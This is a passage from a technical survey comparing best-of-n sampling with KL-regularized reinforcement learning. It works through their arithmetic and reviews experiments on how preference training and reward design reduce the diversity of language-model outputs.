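In the earlier example, random scoring errors reduced 1,000 equally good answers to an effective number of about 135 at β = 0.1. Averaging four judges with independent errors of the same size would raise this to about 607. If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging four would raise it to about 287, and adding more such judges could not raise it above about 368. Averaging would not reduce a preference for machine-like text that all the judges share.

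This calculation assumes that developers average the judges' scores. Keeping only the majority verdict would discard their disagreement, as it does with human annotators.

Even a well-balanced panel combines several tastes into one. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead fit judges to individual people. Their data were yes-or-no verdicts from three experts on the originality and flexibility of 48 stories. GPT-5, shown one example of an expert's judgments, had a correlation of about 0.24 with that expert's other verdicts. Small Qwen models trained with the new method reached 0.52–0.61. The method relies on a score computed from the expert's written explanation, so some of the gain may come from information that a judge wouldn't have about a new story. Policies trained on different people's judges could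 each be narrow and still differ from one another, but the study didn't test this because it trained no policies.

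## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same scores: the arithmetic

Best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference model, ignores the size of the reward margins. Inflated margins therefore do less damage than in reinforcement learning, but tiny margins can do more damage because even the smallest lead determines which response is returned.

### From n draws to a distribution

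Order the responses to a prompt by reward, and let F(y) be the combined reference probability of y and every response that scores below it. Best-of-n returns y or something worse only if all n draws score no higher than y, which happens with probability F(y)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n draws score strictly below y gives

π_n(y) = F(y)^n − (F(y) − π_ref(y))^n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, assuming that no two responses have the same score.

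In the four-response example, the reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give cumulative probabilities of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. For n = 4, their fourth powers are 0.026, 0.240, 0.656 and 1, and the differences between neighbours are the best-of-4 probabilities.

| Response | Reference | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 1, rewards tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.026 | under 0.0001 | 0.085 | 0.0004 |
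| B | 0.3 | 0.215 | 0.003 | 0.173 | 0.007 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.416 | 0.182 | 0.314 | 0.090 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.815 | 0.427 | 0.903 |

Tripling every reward raises the probability of the top response from 0.43 to 0.90 under the KL-regularized optimum. It doesn't change the best-of-n columns, because the order of the scores stays the same.

This also protects best-of-n from uneven inflation, which no choice of β can correct. In the earlier example, two pairs each divided people 60 to 40, but the reward model inflated one of the margins fivefold. If the two responses in each pair are equally likely under the reference model, best-of-2 returns the favored one 75% of the time on both prompts. However, it would also return the favored one 75% of the time if the pair divided people 99 to 1. If the reward model ranks a pair in the wrong order, best-of-n favors the response fewer people prefer.

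*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives a formula that, under strong assumptions, approximates best-of-n as the KL-regularized optimum with a β proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards on a given prompt. This β is about 1.2 standard deviations at n = 4, about 0.6 at n = 16, and still about 0.3 at n = 1,000. Tripling the rewards triples their standard deviation and therefore β, so the resulting distribution stays the same.

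Best-of-n therefore selects as strongly among nearly equal stories as among right and wrong answers. GRPO has the same drawback because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

### At most n times as likely

Best-of-n can return a response only if at least one of the n draws produced it. The chance of that is at most n times the response's reference probability, so best-of-n cannot make a response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model. In the example, best-of-4 raises the probability of D from 0.1 to 0.344, a factor of 3.4.

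The KL-regularized optimum also has a limit on how much it can raise a response's probability, but this limit depends on the scores. The probability can grow by a factor of at most exp((r − average reward) / β), where r is the response's reward and the average is over the reference model's responses. For a response that scores 1 point above average at β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000.

Suppose an odd response has a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model overrates it by one point relative to everything else. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 99.8%. Best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. In practice, reinforcement learning would probably never sample such a response, so it would never learn to produce it. But training samples repeatedly from a changing policy, so a response with a starting probability of one in a thousand can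 become common within a run.

The cap applies only to increases in probability. Best-of-4 cuts the probability of response A from 0.4 to 0.026, and it can reduce the probability of poorly ranked responses to almost zero.

### How far best-of-n moves from the reference model

If the reference model spreads its probability over very many responses, the n draws almost never repeat, and the KL divergence has a simple form. Give each response a rank u, the share of reference responses that score no higher. Draws from the reference model then have ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of n such ranks has density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

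log n + (n − 1) × average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step follows because log u averages −1/n for the highest of n ranks. The result is about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural) at n = 16 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which researchers had long used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. In the four-response example, the bound for n = 4 is 0.64 and the exact value is 0.59. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression was also a poor estimate for a real model, Gemma 9B, already at n = 20 on the prompt "What is the capital of France?" For long answers, the bound is nearly exact. If no response has a reference probability above one in a million, the bound is off by at most 0.0005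 nats at n = 16.

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting distribution than best-of-n can. If a prompt's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the KL-regularized optimum has a divergence of s² / (2β²). With s = 1 and β = 0.1, that is 50 nats, which best-of-n would need about 10^22 draws to match. Trained policies stop short of the optimum, but a policy trained at a typical β may still move much further than best-of-16 can.

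### Near-ties and exact ties

When scores nearly tie, best-of-n narrows outputs more than KL-regularized reinforcement learning does, because it ignores the size of the margin. Suppose a user asks for a random integer, either 1 or 2, the reference model gives each answer half the time, and the reward model scores "2" higher by 0.0001. The KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.1 answers "2" 50.02% of the time. Best-of-4 answers "2" 94% of the time, and best-of-16 does so more than 99.99% of the time.

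The same happens with many answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good and equally likely answers, scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 reduced the effective number to about 135 at the KL-regularized optimum with β = 0.1, and best-of-16 reduces it to about 160. If the errors were ten times smaller, the KL-regularized optimum would keep about 980, but best-of-16 would still keep only about 160, because even the smallest errors rank all the answers.

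Outputs can include fewer distinct strings without covering fewer ideas. If half of the answers suggest tea and half coffee, and the scoring errors are unrelated to the drink, best-of-n still selects each drink about half the time. But suppose tea answers score 0.1 higher on average, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 then selects tea about 54% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 58%, while the KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.1 produces it 73% of the time. A reward model that scores familiar text slightly higher would therefore shift best-of-n much less than the KL-regularized optimum, as long as the scores vary for many other reasons.

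Best-of-n does collapse to each prompt's single top-scoring response when n is large enough. In the four-response example, it returns D 99% of the time at n = 44. The rarer the top-scoring response is, the more draws this takes. A response with a reference probability of one in a million would need about 4.6 million draws to reach 99%.

When responses have exactly equal scores, best-of-n keeps them in the reference model's proportions at any n, just as the KL-regularized optimum does at any β, provided that it breaks ties at random or returns the first of the tied draws. This is because the highest-scoring draws are an ordinary sample from the tied group. A tie-break that prefers the shorter response would not preserve these proportions.

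### Why best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate

A policy's win rate is how often its response beats one from the reference model, with ties counting as half. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n + 1). The n candidates and the opposing response all come from the reference model, so each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, and the opposing response wins at least 1/(n + 1) of the time. At n = 16 the limit is 94.1%.

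Win rate depends only on the ranks of the scores, so a method that uses only ranks loses no information relevant to win rate. Because u^(n−1) = exp((n − 1) × log u), best-of-n has exactly the form of a KL-regularized optimum, with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) describe this equivalence in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* and conclude that best-of-n offers the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

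The policy with the highest win rate uses u as the reward rather than log u, but the difference in win rate is small. When every response is rare, the highest win rate any policy can reach at 1.84 nats is 94.13%, and best-of-16 reaches 94.12%. For n = 4, the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%.

Best-of-n can have a lower expected reward than the KL-regularized optimum at the same divergence, because it ranks responses without using the size of the differences between their rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example of three responses with reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 chooses the middle response half the time and has an expected reward of 0.24, compared with 0.32 for the optimum. Best-of-n comes close to the optimum here only at around n = 50.

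The paper's alternative draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ has the same role as β. As n grows, the result approaches the KL-regularized optimum. Responses with nearly equal rewards have nearly equal chances of being picked, and no response can become more than n times as likely as before, but inflated reward margins again affect the choice. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees that 16 draws come within 0.017 nats of the optimum at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, the same guarantee requires more than 300,000 draws.

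Best-of-n also does well on expected reward under some conditions. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n and reinforcement learning converge as responses get longer, if the reference model picks each token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. Real language models satisfy neither condition.

These results treat the reward model's scores as the true reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and measures expected true reward. Best-of-n can then reach the best possible guarantee only if the reference model already gives good responses enough probability to meet a strict condition. Beyond some n, best-of-n gets worse because more draws turn up more responses that the reward model overrates. On GSM8K, with the OASST reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as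 n grew.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-n more favorably by measuring true win rate. With a well-chosen n, it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among all methods that only draw from the reference model and score the results. Their proof relies on the n-fold cap. If the reward model misorders a share e of the pairs drawn from the reference model, the win rate it predicts for best-of-n is off by at most n × e. This bound is weak for current reward models. The best one that Razin and colleagues trained ordered 66% of such pairs correctly, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless from n = 3 onwards. Best-of-n often works well at much larger n, presumably because most misordered pairs are close in quality.

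Sriraman and Block also propose returning a random response from the top 1/M of the draws. However many responses are drawn, none can then become much more than M times as likely as under the reference model, and those above the cutoff keep the same relative probabilities. The win rate is slightly lower than best-of-n's at the same KL divergence. At 1.84 nats, this method keeps roughly the top 16% of draws and wins 92.0% of the time, while best-of-16 wins 94.1%.

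### What a fair comparison must hold equal

The settings n and β have no common scale, so we learn little about the two methods by comparing best-of-16 with a policy trained at β = 0.1. Best-of-16 may look more varied only because it has moved less from the original model. A fair comparison has to match the two on KL divergence, expected reward or win rate, and the result depends on which of these is matched. In the four-response example, setting β to 0.948 gives the KL-regularized optimum the same divergence as best-of-4.

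| | A | B | C | D | KL | Average reward | Win rate | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.026 | 0.215 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 0.587 | 2.08 | 78.3% | 3.2 |
| Optimum, β = 0.948 | 0.076 | 0.163 | 0.312 | 0.449 | 0.587 | 2.13 | 78.1% | 3.4 |

Each method does slightly better on the measure that suits it. The KL-regularized optimum is also slightly more varied here, because best-of-4 nearly eliminates A. Matching the divergences also removes most of the effect of tripling the rewards. With tripled rewards, the KL-regularized optimum gives D a probability of 0.90, and best-of-21, which has about the same divergence, gives it 0.89.

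Two distributions can score close together on one measure and still differ. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy's KL divergence is no greater than the optimum's and its expected reward is lower by ε, its divergence from the optimum is at most ε/β. In the table, the shortfall of 0.055 corresponds to a divergence of 0.06 between the two rows. At β = 0.1, the same shortfall would allow a divergence of up to 0.55. Similar win rates are even weaker evidence that two distributions are similar. Beirami and colleagues plot both methods for a prompt with three possible responses, and the distributions can differ a good deal even when the tradeoffs between win rate and KL divergence are nearly the same.

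Comparing methods at the same KL divergence can also force their outputs to be equally varied, as measured by entropy. If all responses are equally likely under the reference model, a policy's entropy equals the reference model's entropy minus the policy's KL divergence from that model. Any two methods with the same divergence then produce the same effective number of responses. They can still favor different responses, and so differ in how many distinct ideas they produce.

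The two methods also distribute divergence differently across prompts, which averages over prompts hide. With normally distributed rewards and β = 1, the KL-regularized optimum has a divergence of 0.125 nats on a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 2 nats on one whose scores have a standard deviation of 2. Best-of-n has about the same divergence on both. Reinforcement learning therefore distributes divergence better if the wide spread reflects a real difference between right and wrong answers, but best-of-n is safer if the spread reflects memorized labels.

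### A good ranking is enough for only one of the methods

The two methods also need different things from a reward model. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model, one that orders every pair of responses correctly, is always optimal for best-of-n because it picks the truly best of any n responses.

Policy-gradient training, the kind of reinforcement learning described so far, offers no such guarantee, because it slows down when the rewards of likely responses vary little. Razin and colleagues prove that for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. Training can be much faster with a reward model that misorders nearly every pair of responses, provided that it scores one good response far above the rest.

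They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the measure of true quality. They trained five reward models on its labels and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's own scores without changing their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy, but after they put all the rewards on a common scale, its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training on it raised true quality significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the less accurate models raised true quality more than training on ArmoRM's original scores.

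Across these runs, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The exact figures mean little, because the runs used only a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect. Accuracy mattered more with longer training. The gains from the less accurate models leveled off sooner and could reverse, and accurate models reached a given quality with less KL divergence.

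Developers who train with policy gradients therefore have a reason to prefer reward models that give likely responses widely separated scores, but wide separation also narrows the KL-regularized optimum. With best-of-n, shrinking the margins between scores by any amount would neither reduce quality nor increase variety.

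## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same reward model: what experiments found

Beirami and colleagues proved a bound that limits best-of-16's KL divergence from the reference model to 1.84 nats. A policy trained at a typical β can diverge much further, so best-of-n should reduce variety less than reinforcement learning on the same scores. Kirk and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they used one reward model for both methods. But they report best-of-n's diversity only across prompts, not among outputs for the same prompt.

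### Summaries of Reddit posts

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They also trained a reward model, starting from the same base model and using about 64,000 human comparisons. It picked the preferred summary in 75.8% of test pairs. They then used the reward model for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with β at 0.05, and for best-of-16 sampling from the fine-tuned model.

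With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-16 beat the reference summaries more often than PPO did, and PPO did so more often than the fine-tuned model. (On a separate test of following instructions, PPO did better than best-of-16.)

PPO made summaries of the same post much more alike. Judging by the paper's plots, EAD fell from roughly 0.8 to 0.4, and embedding distance from a little over 0.4 to about 0.3. The entailment-based measure barely changed.

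Across prompts, with one summary per post, diversity scores differed by only a few hundredths. PPO scored below the fine-tuned model on EAD and embedding distance, and best-of-16 scored the same or higher. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain PPO's loss of across-prompt diversity, because best-of-16 used the same reward model and didn't lose that diversity.

That conclusion is fair for best-of-16, but the two methods applied very different amounts of optimization pressure. The plot of PPO's KL divergence during training has a scale that runs to 15 nats. If the reward model slightly favors certain stock phrases, the effect could be too small to notice after best-of-16 but obvious after PPO.

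Sampling temperature also complicates the comparison. Kirk and colleagues drew the best-of-16 candidates at a temperature of 0.7, which gave better summaries than 1.0, but they describe sampling every policy at 1.0 for the diversity tests. If they kept best-of-16 at 0.7 for those tests, the lower temperature put it at a disadvantage, which makes its diversity result more impressive. If they switched to 1.0, its quality and diversity scores come from different settings.

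### What one summary per post can hide

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, this time using best-of-64. The table gives the embedding distances for three of those sizes.

| OPT model | Per prompt: fine-tuned | Per prompt: PPO | Across prompts: fine-tuned | Across prompts: PPO | Across prompts: best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
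| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The largest PPO policy produced almost the same summary every time for a given post. Its per-prompt EAD was 0.07, compared with 0.79 for the fine-tuned model. But its across-prompt embedding distance was as high as the fine-tuned model's and slightly higher than best-of-64's.

Best-of-16's good across-prompt scores therefore don't show whether it keeps much variety for a single post, but the arithmetic suggests that it does. If all summaries were equally likely at the start, best-of-16 would divide their effective number by about 6, and best-of-64 by about 24. A post has so many possible summaries that 16 samples would still almost never repeat, though they might become more alike in content.

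The small OPT models also show that a reward model can narrow a policy even when its accuracy is close to chance. In a check on the three smallest sizes, the reward models picked the preferred summary 48%, 50% and 54% of the time, yet PPO still cut the smallest model's per-prompt embedding distance by 70%. A reward model's scores can be nearly useless for judging quality and still consistently favor some texts, which is enough for a policy to concentrate on them.

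### A heavier KL penalty gave less variety

Kirk and colleagues tested β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1 with LLaMA. Higher values gave less per-prompt diversity and generally worse summaries, although in theory raising β should keep a policy closer to the reference model.

The optimal policy would not behave this way. If a prompt's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum is 200 nats from the reference model at β = 0.05 and only half a nat away at β = 1. A fully trained policy at β = 1 should therefore have been nearly as varied as the fine-tuned model. Something in the training must have narrowed these policies, but Kirk and colleagues don't identify it. Their PPO runs normalized the advantages, so noise may have had more influence when the penalty left little reward to gain, but nobody has tested this explanation on these models. A developer can't count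 on a larger β to restore variety.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Several methods train a policy to produce in a single attempt what best-of-n would have selected, which avoids drawing n responses every time. A policy that imitated best-of-n perfectly would produce equally varied responses. In practice, the policy's responses may be more or less varied, depending partly on how the training measures the mismatch between the policy and best-of-n.

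Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) combine the forward and backward KL divergences in *BOND*. Minimizing the forward divergence leads to ordinary fine-tuning on the winners of best-of-n, while minimizing the backward divergence leads to reinforcement learning with a reward equal to the logarithm of a response's rank among the reference model's responses. They warn that the forward version can spread probability too widely and that the backward version can make entropy collapse. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) also describes the backward version as mode-seeking. GX-Chen and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a policy flexible enough to match the target exactly would reach the same distribution under either divergence.

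Sessa and colleagues compared the forward version, the backward version and an equal mix of the two on news summaries, with best-of-8 as the target. The mix brought the policy close to best-of-8 by both measures. It also raised the responses' ranks about as much as the backward version did, and more than the forward version did.

Their full method repeatedly trains the policy to imitate best-of-2 from a recent version of itself, so n grows with each round. Since the best of two best-of-2 responses is a best-of-4 response, four rounds of perfect imitation would give best-of-16 and twenty would give best-of-1,048,576, about 12.9 nats from the reference model. The cap on how much more likely a response can become doubles with every round. In runs with Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the reward kept rising and the KL divergence grew steadily. Imitating best-of-n this way therefore limits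 narrowing only if developers stop early. The runs also included a comparison with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, at four values of β from 0.001 to 1. At a given KL divergence, the policy trained to imitate best-of-n earned more reward than any of the REINFORCE policies.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) imitate best-of-n using only the backward KL divergence. They trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts and compared their method with PPO on the same reward model, setting n to 100 and β to 0.05. A larger reward model judged the results. Real best-of-100 did best at all four sampling temperatures. Their method clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and roughly matched it at 0.75 and 1.

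Gui and colleagues train on both the best and the worst of n responses. They report high win rates with minimal effects on "off-target aspects of the generations". This is encouraging for variety, but a policy's responses can be repetitive even if their typical length or style hasn't changed. In Amini and colleagues' experiment, Gui and colleagues' method was competitive only at the two lower temperatures.

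None of these results settles whether a policy trained to imitate best-of-n keeps its variety, because Sessa and colleagues and Amini and colleagues compare policies by reward, win rate and KL divergence. Amini and colleagues did find that average reward fell for every method as the temperature rose, which wouldn't happen if a policy had put all its probability on one summary per post. The policies therefore hadn't collapsed completely, but they could still have lost much of their variety.

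### Training for the best of k attempts

If someone will later select the best of k responses, a model can be trained to maximize the average reward of that best response, an objective called max@k. When rewards are only 0 or 1, max@k equals pass@k, the chance that at least one of the k responses succeeds.

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems with GRPO, using the share of tests passed as the reward. On CodeContests, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, while the chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The entropy of the model's outputs also fell. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) cites other studies in which post-trained models were less likely than their base models to succeed at least once in many attempts.

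Max@k training changes the credit each response gets. Suppose four programs pass 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the tests, and k is 2. There are six possible pairs, and each program's credit is the sum of the best scores in the pairs that include it, divided by six. The credits are 0.28, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.50. The two worst programs get the same credit because neither has the best score when paired with either of the other two. After GRPO's usual standardization, the advantage of the program that passes half the tests changes from 0.20 to −0.19, so training no longer favors safe but mediocre programs.

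With pass-or-fail rewards, the objective also shifts effort towards hard problems. For k = 8, a small increase in the chance of solving a problem raises the objective by about 5.6 times that increase if the policy currently solves the problem 5% of the time, but by only 0.06 times if it solves it half the time.

Bagirov and colleagues adapted this objective to training that reuses slightly outdated samples, as most current methods do. The table shows the average share of tests passed by a single program and by the best of 128.

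| Training | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| GRPO, one epoch | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| GRPO, four epochs | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |
| Max@k, one epoch | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

After one epoch, max@k training scored higher than GRPO on the best of 128 attempts, by 0.017 on CodeContests and 0.008 on LiveCodeBench, but lower on single attempts. The advantage is small, partly because GRPO had done little harm to best-of-128 scores. On LiveCodeBench, four epochs of GRPO gave a better result than one epoch of max@k training.

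The max@k objective also rewards variety only when it raises the chance that at least one sample succeeds. A policy that always wrote the same correct program would have a perfect max@k score. With a learned reward model and no KL penalty, so would a policy that always gave the top-scoring response. Max@k training can therefore help on problems where the policy often fails, but it doesn't reward the policy for keeping five equally good stories instead of one. Bagirov and colleagues tested it with unit tests as the reward, not a learned reward model.

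### How much narrowing comes from preference training?

Kirk and colleagues compared PPO with the fine-tuned model it started from, which isolates the effect of the last stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues compared preference training with the other stages in Olmo 3. The table shows how much embedding distance each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the pretrained model's distance, averaged over 15 tasks.

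| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

DPO is the only stage here that learns from preferences. The variety lost during DPO equals about 6% of the total loss in Think and 35% in Instruct. Those shares depend on the order of the stages, since DPO can only remove variety that remains after fine-tuning. DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining distance in Think and over a third in Instruct.

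Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when fine-tuning has already narrowed a model, the preferred and rejected responses are both close to what it would write anyway, so DPO has little to change. Kirk and colleagues' results fit this idea. Unlike Think, which had been trained on the outputs of just two models, their LLaMA model had been trained on human-written summaries. Its outputs were still quite varied when PPO began, and PPO then made them much narrower.

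However, the two versions of Olmo 3 differ in more than their fine-tuning data. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its variety, and it restored some of that variety, so Instruct's 38% loss doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning a pretrained model directly. DPO also used different preference pairs for the two versions, and a GPT model judged some of the pairs for Instruct. All the models were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, but the recommended setting for the pretrained model is 1.0, where it would probably have looked more varied and the losses larger.

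The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy variety, even with no KL penalty, though some of that variety survived because training had changed the models little. On creative writing, RL-Zero kept about 100% of the pretrained model's embedding distance, and a judge preferred its stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models got 50–61% of answers right, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Variety also depended on the reward. Models trained on instruction-following checks kept 99% of the distance on average, and those trained on programming tests kept 88%.

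Verifiable rewards can also sharply narrow a model's outputs on a particular task. The last stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the pretrained model's embedding distance on GSM8K, but an average of only 5% across all tasks.

### Variety among good answers

According to Karouzos and colleagues, Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that preference-tuned models retain more diversity than other models when only high-quality outputs count. This finding and the narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues found among correct answers can both be true, depending on what one counts, although they seem to contradict each other.

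Suppose a pretrained model writes 16 stories, of which four are good and all four have different plots. After preference training, 15 of the 16 are good, but they have only six plots among them. The trained model scores higher on the number of distinct good answers, six instead of four, but lower on the average distance between good answers, because two of its good stories picked at random are more likely to have the same plot.

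Karouzos and colleagues' figures for GSM8K resemble the second half of this example. The pretrained model gave about 8.5 correct answers out of 16, with an effective number of 1.7 different solutions among them. Think and Instruct gave about 15 correct answers, but these were slightly more alike, with an effective number of 1.3 to 1.6.

Whether the remaining variety is useful depends on the task. On MATH-Algebra, Karouzos and colleagues compared an RL-Zero model to Think with its reasoning switched off. Each was right about 49% of the time on single attempts, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common answer out of 16 raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the other model. Since both started at the same accuracy, the difference can't come from one having more room to improve. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct in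 one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%), but Instruct solved more within 16 attempts (98.2% to 95.7%).

### The comparison that is still missing

No stage of Olmo 3's training used reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, so the study can show how much variety the model lost during preference training, but not how much of that loss came from the reward scores rather than the training algorithm.

Kirk and colleagues used both PPO and best-of-16, but the two differed in method and in distance from the fine-tuned model. To separate the effects of method and distance, one could stop PPO when its KL divergence from the fine-tuned model matched best-of-16's, then compare the summaries each produced for the same post at the same temperature. Both methods discard poor summaries, so that loss would also distort this comparison less than a comparison with the fine-tuned model. Sampling 16 best-of-16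 summaries for each of 500 posts would take 128,000 generations, fewer than the 192,000 in Kirk and colleagues' full schedule for a single PPO run. Adding a policy trained to imitate best-of-16 would show whether imitation preserves the variety of best-of-16's summaries.

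## Rewards that level off or express disagreement

The experiments with best-of-n and PPO used the reward model's scores unchanged, but a developer can also modify the scores before training a policy on them. Some designs make the reward level off, so that an excellent answer scores only slightly higher than a good one. Others predict a distribution of scores for each response, or use several reward models, so that averaging doesn't hide disagreement between people. To preserve variety, a design has to reduce the differences in reward among good answers while still discouraging bad ones, and experiments with trained policies have to confirm that it works.

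### A reward that flattens above a good answer

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that Bradley-Terry scores have no diminishing returns. If one response beats a decent answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, few readers would notice the difference, but the scores are 2.3 points apart. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the model giving the second response rather than the first by about 10 billion.

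Their remedy starts from a reference response, a chosen answer to the same prompt with score r₀. They call a response good if people would prefer it to this answer. The policy should then follow the reference model's distribution, reweighted by each response's chance of being good:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × P(good)^(1/β)

The KL-regularized optimum has the form π_ref(y) × exp(reward / β), so the two match if the reward is log P(good). Under the Bradley-Terry model, P(good) is σ(r(y) − r₀), which gives the new reward:

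u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r₀)

Well below the reference response, this curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1, so the reward rises by nearly as much as the score. Above it, the curve flattens. Responses that score 2 and 4 points above the reference response get rewards of −0.127 and −0.018, only 0.11 apart. At β = 0.1, if the two are equally likely under the reference model, the higher-scoring one is about 3 times as likely as the other under the optimal policy. With the original scores as rewards, it would be about 5 × 10⁸ times as likely.

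The table gives these odds for four kinds of reward. Distances are in points above or below the reference response.

| Reward | 4 above against 2 above | 2 above against 2 below | 2 below against 4 below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Log-sigmoid | 3.0 | 5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Sigmoid | 2.8 | 2,000 | 2.8 |
| Original score, capped at r₀ | 1 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁸ |

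The log-sigmoid therefore flattens differences among good answers while still keeping bad ones out. It also limits the harm from inflated margins. Suppose a prompt's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and r₀ is at their 85th percentile, the value Wang and colleagues recommend. At β = 0.1, the optimum is about 2.9 nats from the reference model, roughly as far as best-of-48. With the untransformed scores, it would be 50 nats away. If inflation stretched the scores enormously, the log-sigmoid optimum would approach a random draw from the top 15% of responses, which is 1.9 nats from the reference model.

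The flat part starts at a higher score when β is small. A response g points above the reference response still falls short of the maximum reward by about e^(−g), and this shortfall stops mattering only when g exceeds roughly log(1/β), which is 2.3 points at β = 0.1 and 6.9 points at β = 0.001. At β = 0.001, the odds favoring a response 4 points above the reference over one 2 points above it are back up to about 10⁴⁷ to 1.

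The transformation also helps little on prompts where all the answers are about equally good, because their scores all lie close to r₀, where the slope is about one half. In the earlier example, scoring errors reduced 1,000 equally good answers to an effective number of about 135. The log-sigmoid raises that to about 600, but doubling β would do the same. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation would equalize all the answers above its threshold, even those just above it.

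### What the log-sigmoid did to trained policies

Wang and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 models with PPO on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. They used several values of β and compared policies at similar KL divergences. According to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the original reward at every divergence. Policies trained on the transformed reward also produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores.

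They did not measure diversity, but they observed that the policy trained on the original harmlessness scores began to give similar answers to different questions as it moved further from the reference model. At about 14 nats, its most common theme was advice to talk to a professional, such as a therapist or a lawyer. The transformed reward made this advice much less common and reduced the helpfulness policy's tendency to answer in lists. This suggests less narrowing across prompts, but it doesn't show whether responses to the same prompt became more varied.

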